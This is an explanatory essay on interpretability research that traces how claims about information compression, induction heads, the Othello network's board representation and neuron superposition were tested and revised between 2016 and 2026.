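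Saxe and colleagues also tested the other parts of the theory and found that networks could do well on new inputs without compressing, or do badly despite compressing. Compression was about as strong when every correction used all the training data, which removes the noise that was supposed to cause it.

Part of the idea has held up. When Saxe's team gave networks some inputs that were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about those inputs, but they lost it while learning the task, not in a later phase. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Marylou Gabrié and colleagues also found compression in some ReLU networks, in tasks that mixed relevant and irrelevant information. The theory's authors disputed how their critics estimated information, and *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports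 finding the two phases again with yet another estimator.

When the result changes with the estimator, it helps to study networks that leave less freedom in choosing one. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) works out when the measurement is reliable, then applies it to networks restricted to two-valued numbers. It concludes that compression does not necessarily mean better performance on new inputs, and that many earlier analyses can't be trusted even on whether a compression phase exists.

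The original explanation of why networks generalise failed the test of controls within a year, but researchers still use the information bottleneck framework. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies it to the training of language models, and *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines its quantities so that compression appears in many cases where the old version shows none. By Lakatos's standard, such a revision counts as progress only if it predicts something new that turns out to be true.

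### Induction heads

Language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it, and they can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. People call both abilities in-context learning. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in small transformers that could contribute to in-context learning. It uses two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the model has read "red fox sees red" and has to predict the next word.

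1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each word to the one before it and copies that word's identity forward. The position of "fox" now carries the note "after red", and "sees" carries "after fox".
2. At the last "red", a head in a later layer looks for a position with the note "after red". It finds "fox".
3. The later head copies "fox" to the output and so raises its score.

The second of these is the induction head. It finds the position by giving each one a match score s and turning the scores into attention weights:

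weight of position i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^s over all positions)

If "fox" scores 4 and the other three positions score 0, "fox" receives 54.6/57.6, or 95% of the attention. A one-layer transformer normally can't do this, because the information used in the search has to be in place before the search begins. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean, so researchers can detect induction heads by showing a model a random string of tokens twice. A head that attends to the right place in the second copy cannot be relying on memorised phrases.

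In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly in every model with more than one layer, and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models didn't form induction heads or improve abruptly. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer had access to the previous token, one-layer models also improved abruptly.

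They also removed heads one at a time, but only in the small models. To their credit, they graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models, up to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
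| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Other teams soon found induction heads in models that Anthropic had not trained, including in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova took two open models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and removed the small percentage of heads that scored highest for induction. The models' accuracy on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, almost to the level of guessing, and examples in the prompt helped them much less on language tasks.

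Those experiments left open whether the removed heads were also doing something else. Given the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; big", a model should answer "small", but it can't copy that word because the prompt doesn't contain it. Olsson and colleagues had seen some induction heads match words by meaning, which might help. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found a different kind of head, whose output seems to represent the task itself. They added up these heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum a function vector. Adding the vector for opposites to a model's activations can make the model give opposites even when the prompt has no examples.

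In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. Some heads score highly on the measures for both, so removing "the induction heads" can remove function-vector heads too. When they separated the two kinds, they found that learning from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads did little damage. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggested that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the function-vector mechanism.

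The two teams also measured different things. A model can lower its loss over a long text by repeating names and phrases, which is what induction heads do best. To improve its few-shot accuracy, the measure on which function-vector heads mattered most, it has to work out a task. So the mechanism passed every test, but the claim that it accounts for most in-context learning did not hold up for few-shot learning in larger models. Biderman and colleagues still call induction heads a success story, because researchers followed them through training and in different settings. They add that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, which further complicates its link to induction heads.

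### The Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

The model might have memorised sequences, so the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded games beginning with one of the four possible first moves. On games with that opening, the copy was wrong only 0.02% of the time. They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on about 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

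To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until their probe read one square differently. If the network does use it, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, it averaged 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is better evidence than a successful ROME edit, because Li's team chose the edits only by their effect on the probe's reading, not by the moves the network then predicted.

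In the first study, linear probes failed to recover the board, which suggested that the network stores it in a complicated form. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the first study, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network plays both sides, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white.

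| Disc belongs to | Player to move | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | Black |
| Player to move | White | White |
| Opponent | Black | White |
| Opponent | White | Black |

A probe has to compute XOR or its opposite to get the colour from the first two columns, and no straight-line rule can do that. Li's more flexible probe had computed it itself. When the researchers instead trained straight-line probes to predict "mine", "theirs" or "empty", the probes were right on more than 99% of squares in the later layers. Adding or subtracting the matching direction changed the network's moves about as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits. As with multiplication modulo a prime, choosing a better description made the explanation much shorter.

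People outside the original team have since extended the result. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found that linear probes can also read the state of the board from inside a network trained on transcripts of chess games, and that he could change the network's moves by editing its representation of the board. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and reported that they all learned the board layout.

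Other checks found limits. Two different openings can lead to the same position, after which the same moves are legal. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether Li's networks treat such openings alike. The network trained on random games usually did, but a version trained on championship games, which cover a much narrower range of positions, failed on most pairs even though nearly all its moves were legal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post from the same year, found that the network works out the board with many small rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure for flipping discs. So the network does track the board and use it, but saying that it has learned the rules of Othello would claim too much.

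### Which early evidence lasted

The years in the table run from the first clear statement of each claim to the test that did most to settle or narrow it. Choosing that test takes judgement, especially for the claim about attention.

| Claim | First evidence | Decisive test | Years until the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights explain answers | Highlighted words that looked sensible | Changing the weights and watching the answer | 3 (2016 to 2019) | Failed as a general rule; selected heads are informative |
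| Networks generalise because they compress their inputs | Information measured during training in small tanh networks | Replacing tanh with ReLU | 1 (2017 to 2018) | Failed as a general explanation; networks can still discard irrelevant information |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Removal of heads in small models, correlation in large ones | Separating them from function-vector heads | 3 (2022 to 2025) | The mechanism held up; its share of few-shot learning was too high |
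| A network trained on Othello moves keeps a board | Probes, a random-weights control and edits to the board | Probes for "mine" and "theirs", with simpler edits | 1 (2022 to 2023) | Held up in a simpler form, with limits that depend on the training data |

In these four cases, the best early sign that a claim would hold up was a controlled intervention whose result the claim had predicted. The two claims that mostly held up had this evidence from the start. The other two rested on pictures or curves that were consistent with them, and nobody had yet changed the factor that was supposed to matter.

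The same pattern appears within the two more successful cases. Olsson's team removed heads only in small models, and the part of their claim that later failed concerned larger models, where they had only correlations. Li's team tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board by editing that representation, and their claim that it does has survived. They based their other claim, that the representation had a complicated form, on a comparison of two kinds of probe, and that claim later failed.

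Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the rule would have exceptions. For example, ROME's edits worked even in layers where the edited fact did not seem to be stored. An intervention is good evidence for a claim only if a different result would have counted against the claim.

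## A claim followed from 2020 to 2026: do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In 2020 a group of researchers described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known example of the wider claim that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and much of the field spent the following years building tools to separate those concepts. In October 2026 one of the researchers announced that they had misinterpreted the neuron.

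### Cats, cars and dogs

The neuron that responds to both cats and cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined neuron by neuron. Most of the findings were encouraging. A neuron that detected cars, for instance, drew on neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies, and responded most when the windows were above the wheels. But some neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The neuron for cats and cars was the most famous of these.

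They also followed the car detector into the next layer, where the network seemed to spread "car" over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that networks do it to save room. If dogs and cars seldom matter in the same picture, the two can share neurons, and a later layer can determine from the combination which one is present.

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one of several hypotheses about their cause. Suppose a network has two features, A and B, and two neurons that compute A + B and A − B. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the network has as many neurons as features, so it is not short of neurons. Adding the two activations and halving the result gives A exactly.

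### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition sounds as if it shouldn't work, because two numbers can't hold three independent ones. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built very small networks, which they called toy models, to find out when it does. A toy model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a bias, which we ignore in the example below. With two numbers to represent three features, the network can give each feature its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two.

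| Features present | The two numbers in h | Readings for A, B, C | After the max step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because the false readings for the other two are negative and the max step sets them to zero. When two features occur together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The triangle is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the triangle's expected squared error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for a network that stores A and B properly and ignores C. If each is present half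 the time, the triangle's error is higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.50.

The trained toy models behaved much as this sum suggests. When features were common, the models stored only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the models stored more of them, arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

This proved that superposition is possible and that ordinary training can produce it. It could not show that InceptionV1 or any language model uses superposition. Unlike neurons, the squeezed numbers in most of the experiments also did not pass through a max step of their own, a difference that seemed minor at the time.

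### Separating the features with a second network

If a network has folded its features together, researchers have to unfold them before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this without being told what the features are. It turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list f, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

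The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions. The second, the sparsity term, penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The triangle shows why the sparsity term is needed. An autoencoder that has learned the three directions can rebuild the point (1, 0) from A alone at strength 1. It can also use A at 1.5 and B and C at 0.5 each, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the sparsity term is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the one that uses a single feature.

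The same term also introduces errors. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder lowers its loss from 0.20 to 0.19 by setting A to 0.9 instead of 1, so it slightly understates every feature. The term can also favour combined features over separate ones. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0) and "car" is (0, 1). Describing a red car with both items adds 2λ to the loss, but using a single "red car" item that points between them adds only 1.41λ. If red cars are common enough in the data, the autoencoder may learn that item even though the network handles colour and object separately.

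Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They found features that nobody could have found by looking at single neurons, such as one for Hebrew script, which did not appear among the examples that most strongly activated any neuron. When they increased the activation of a feature for base64, a way of writing files as text, the model produced base64. A rater scored the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while features typically scored 12.

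Work on image models seemed to confirm that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The network studied in *Zoom In* has neurons that detect curves at different angles, but some angles are missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders found detectors for the missing angles and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

But it was unclear whether the autoencoders were finding the network's own features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, changing only the random starting values. Two autoencoders with 131,072 features each shared about 30% of their features. An older design that used the sparsity term above was more consistent across starting values than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

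The autoencoders' results could differ this much even if every feature they found were real. If the model had about 437,000 real features and each autoencoder found 131,072 of them at random, two autoencoders would share about 30% of their features. Even then, neither list would be a complete inventory of the model's features.

Reconstruction errors were a more practical problem. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* pointed out in 2024 that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction typically reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao largely agreed and proposed also judging autoencoders on how well people can explain their features. Autoencoders' disappointing results in practical tests and on networks with random weights came later.

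### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons with GPT-4. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In an October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the field misread its main examples of superposition.

According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. This reading is better than "cats and cars" by Woodward's standard, because it predicts how the neuron will respond to pictures that contain neither. It would fail if a round-faced cat activated the neuron as strongly as a fox.

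The researchers' tools were partly to blame. To see what a neuron detects, they had used an algorithm to generate the picture that activated it most. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese report, explains that the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures whatever the neuron detected. The "dog" neurons that received the car signal turned out to detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a car seen from the front.

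Cammarata also checked whether any later neuron reads "car" back out of that combination, as the superposition story requires, and found none. The circuit was the only example in *Zoom In* and the only one he ever saw. To his knowledge, nobody has published another with the right structure.

Even so, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which he says made the late layers overflow. He trained a newer design, ConvNeXt, on the same data at about the same size, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones different neurons responded to different kinds. He did not see neurons in the small networks combine cars with anything unrelated.

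He also cut one of InceptionV1's layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If a shortage of neurons makes networks mix unrelated concepts, the ten neurons should have mixed them. Instead, they detected broader shapes, such as curves in general rather than curves at one angle.

That test is weaker than it looks, because curves appear in almost every photograph and the toy models packed features together only when those features were rare. When features were common, the toy models kept the most useful information at the expense of detail, roughly as this layer did. The networks of different sizes are better evidence, since particular kinds of car are rare.

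### What the 90% counts

The essay's best-known number comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its neurons can be negative as well as positive, because each one multiplies two weighted sums, a and b:

h = g(a)·b

Here g(a) is close to a when a is well above zero and close to zero when a is well below it, so a acts as a gate and b determines the sign of h. If a is 3, h is about 5.7 when b is 2 and about −5.7 when b is −2. If a is −3, h is near zero for both values of b. The neuron then multiplies its fixed list of numbers by h and adds the result to the model's running total. A neuron can therefore do one job when h is positive and another when h is negative, so Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately.

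He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. The earlier OpenAI project had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The two projects' figures aren't comparable because their models, tools and definitions differ.

Cammarata says his own number also depends on what one counts as "one thing" and how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He doesn't consider a single score very important, but kept one because early readers felt lost without it. In small samples that he examined closely, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures when strongly active.

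Most of the apparent mixing that remains is, in his view, recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then adds others, each linked to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Watching a neuron add concepts during training is good evidence for such a path. Without that evidence, the idea could account for almost any mixture, because a patient person can link almost any two things in a few steps. 雷峰网 illustrates the process with a neuron that gets from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of round objects and dogs in fields. To test whether such links are too easy to find, someone could give people random pairs of concepts alongside pairs that share a neuron, and see whether they find equally convincing links for both.

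### The companion study

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, followed in November with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, so its neurons are divided into groups, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few groups.

They first tested whether a few neurons account for most of the model's performance on each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. The rise looks larger if it is converted into training compute, as Bushnaq does when scoring autoencoders. For Chinchilla, whose predicted loss was 1.94, Hoffmann's scaling law implies that a model trained with about a quarter of the compute would have a loss 2.9% higher.

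They then traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use it, and grouped its strong activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description restored 73% of the performance recoverable after removing the neuron. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

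The last result is the hardest to get by luck. The 95% is less impressive, because strong activations were common in the test but are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the second model is wrong 5% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. DeepTech深科技 reports an earlier test on 200 random neurons, in which the agents had to write passages that should activate a neuron and similar ones that should not. Among the descriptions that could be assessed, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of those meant not to.

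### Replies, and an argument about where superposition happens

Other researchers were less enthusiastic than the essay's first readers. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton said it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

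Goodfire has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire had previously promoted the opposite approach. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* was built on sparse autoencoders, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with the company's founder, credited his team with disentangling superposition. Because Goodfire sells understanding of neural networks, it benefits from announcing that understanding under either theory. This is a reason to want outside tests, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

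Some outside support had already come in January 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that circuits traced through ordinary neurons are as sparse as circuits traced through autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that had done most to popularise autoencoders. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" to the output both for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for a book of the Bible, the Gospel of John. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

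If neurons seldom mix concepts, superposition may still happen elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, places it in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. This is plausible because Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter model has 458,752 neurons that all write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers per token, so they cannot all have a direction to themselves. Linsefors argues that packing features together in the neurons too would create more interference than the network could tolerate, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

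She also cites a method that splits a model's weights into parts and yielded fewer active parts than neurons. Goodfire developed that method, so it adds less independent support than her other reasons. But her view fits the toy models of 2022, whose squeezed numbers had no max step and so were more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons. Elhage's team may have been right about superposition, and others may have looked for it in the wrong place.

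### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. Cammarata counts poles, and a pole counts as understood if its strong activations have one main job that somebody can state. Hilton's figure covers the whole model. Knowing that a neuron is active for the Titanic does not explain how thousands of weights make it active, or what the model does with that activation.

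A simple sum shows how quickly a high score for the parts can become a low score for the whole. Suppose an explanation of one answer is complete only if we understand every neuron that contributed to it, and that we understand each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. For an answer that depends on 88 neurons, the chance of a complete explanation is

0.9^88 ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

This calculation isn't Hilton's. It is too harsh because an explanation with a small gap can still be useful, and too generous because it treats a labeled neuron as fully understood. Both numbers are defensible for different questions, but neither is precise enough to track progress, since two people could apply the same standard to the same model and get very different results.

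### The claim under five tests

Cammarata claims that most neurons in modern language models have one main function and rarely mix unrelated concepts. This is now the claim to test, and it has undergone some of the same tests as earlier claims about networks.

| Test | Result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Passed for strong activations on ordinary text | Unusual text |
| Intervention | Mostly passed | Weak activations, and combinations of neurons |
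| Compression | Passed for single neurons, not for whole models | An account of how the neurons work together |
| Use | Partly passed | A task on which neurons beat trained methods |
| Null controls | Not settled | The same scores for networks with random weights |

On prediction, testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers need explanations most where a model behaves unexpectedly. testingthewaters would like to see the descriptions tested on texts such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The BERT neuron that seemed to mean one thing on Quora and another on Wikipedia is a good reason to run these tests.

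The interventions go beyond most earlier work on neuron labels because the simulated activations had to both match recorded activations and keep the model working. They provide less evidence about the activations that Tigges and colleagues set aside. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an earlier attempt to make neurons easier to read by changing a network's design. The change worked for many neurons, but its designers suspected that other features remained spread across neurons and had a large effect only when no readable feature was active. Studying only the strongest activations could miss such features.

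The sharpest outside challenge has come from work on compression. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number of neurons needed rose.

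| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Labeling 286,000 neurons with ten words each would take almost 3 million words, and those labels would cover only one token. Researchers can probably ignore most of these neurons when they ask a narrow question, as they do in circuit tracing. The post's title is a little unfair, because each neuron could represent a single concept and there could still be too many neurons for anyone to follow. The post shows that larger models are not becoming simpler to explain in full.

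Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. These are promising early results for an approach that needs no training, and neurons have already done better than autoencoder features in some of the same roles.

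The null controls matter most because several earlier claims failed them. Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in arbitrary directions as readily as in real neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their comparisons, but a network with random weights is a separate control, and labels for autoencoder features did badly on it.

Another check has already raised doubts. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. When it sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so sorting the text accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The check has not yet been run on the model that Goodfire studied, whose router depends much less on which token it is sorting.

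### Has the field lost something?

If the neuron detects V shapes, researchers who believed it was a cat-and-car neuron have replaced a poor model of what its activation depends on with a better one, and can predict how it would respond to a flame or a fox. This is progress on Dellsén's and Popper's accounts, even though the field has given up its founding example and has one fewer accepted result. On Bird's account, it becomes progress only once the evidence is good enough for anyone to know that the new reading is right.

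The mathematics of the toy models is unaffected, but the field lost a reason for applying it to neurons, which is embarrassing mainly because the reason was so weak. Much of the evidence from image models came from one circuit that nobody had repeated in six years, even as researchers cited it, extended it and used a great deal of computing power to study its consequences. Someone could have checked in a few weeks whether a later neuron read the car signal back out.

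The new account has some of the same weaknesses. It comes mostly from one company, its central number depends on what counts as one job, and someone who confidently misinterpreted a neuron in 2020 could do so again. But it has more evidence than *Zoom In* had for superposition, and critics began testing it within weeks. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate next by labelling neurons independently.
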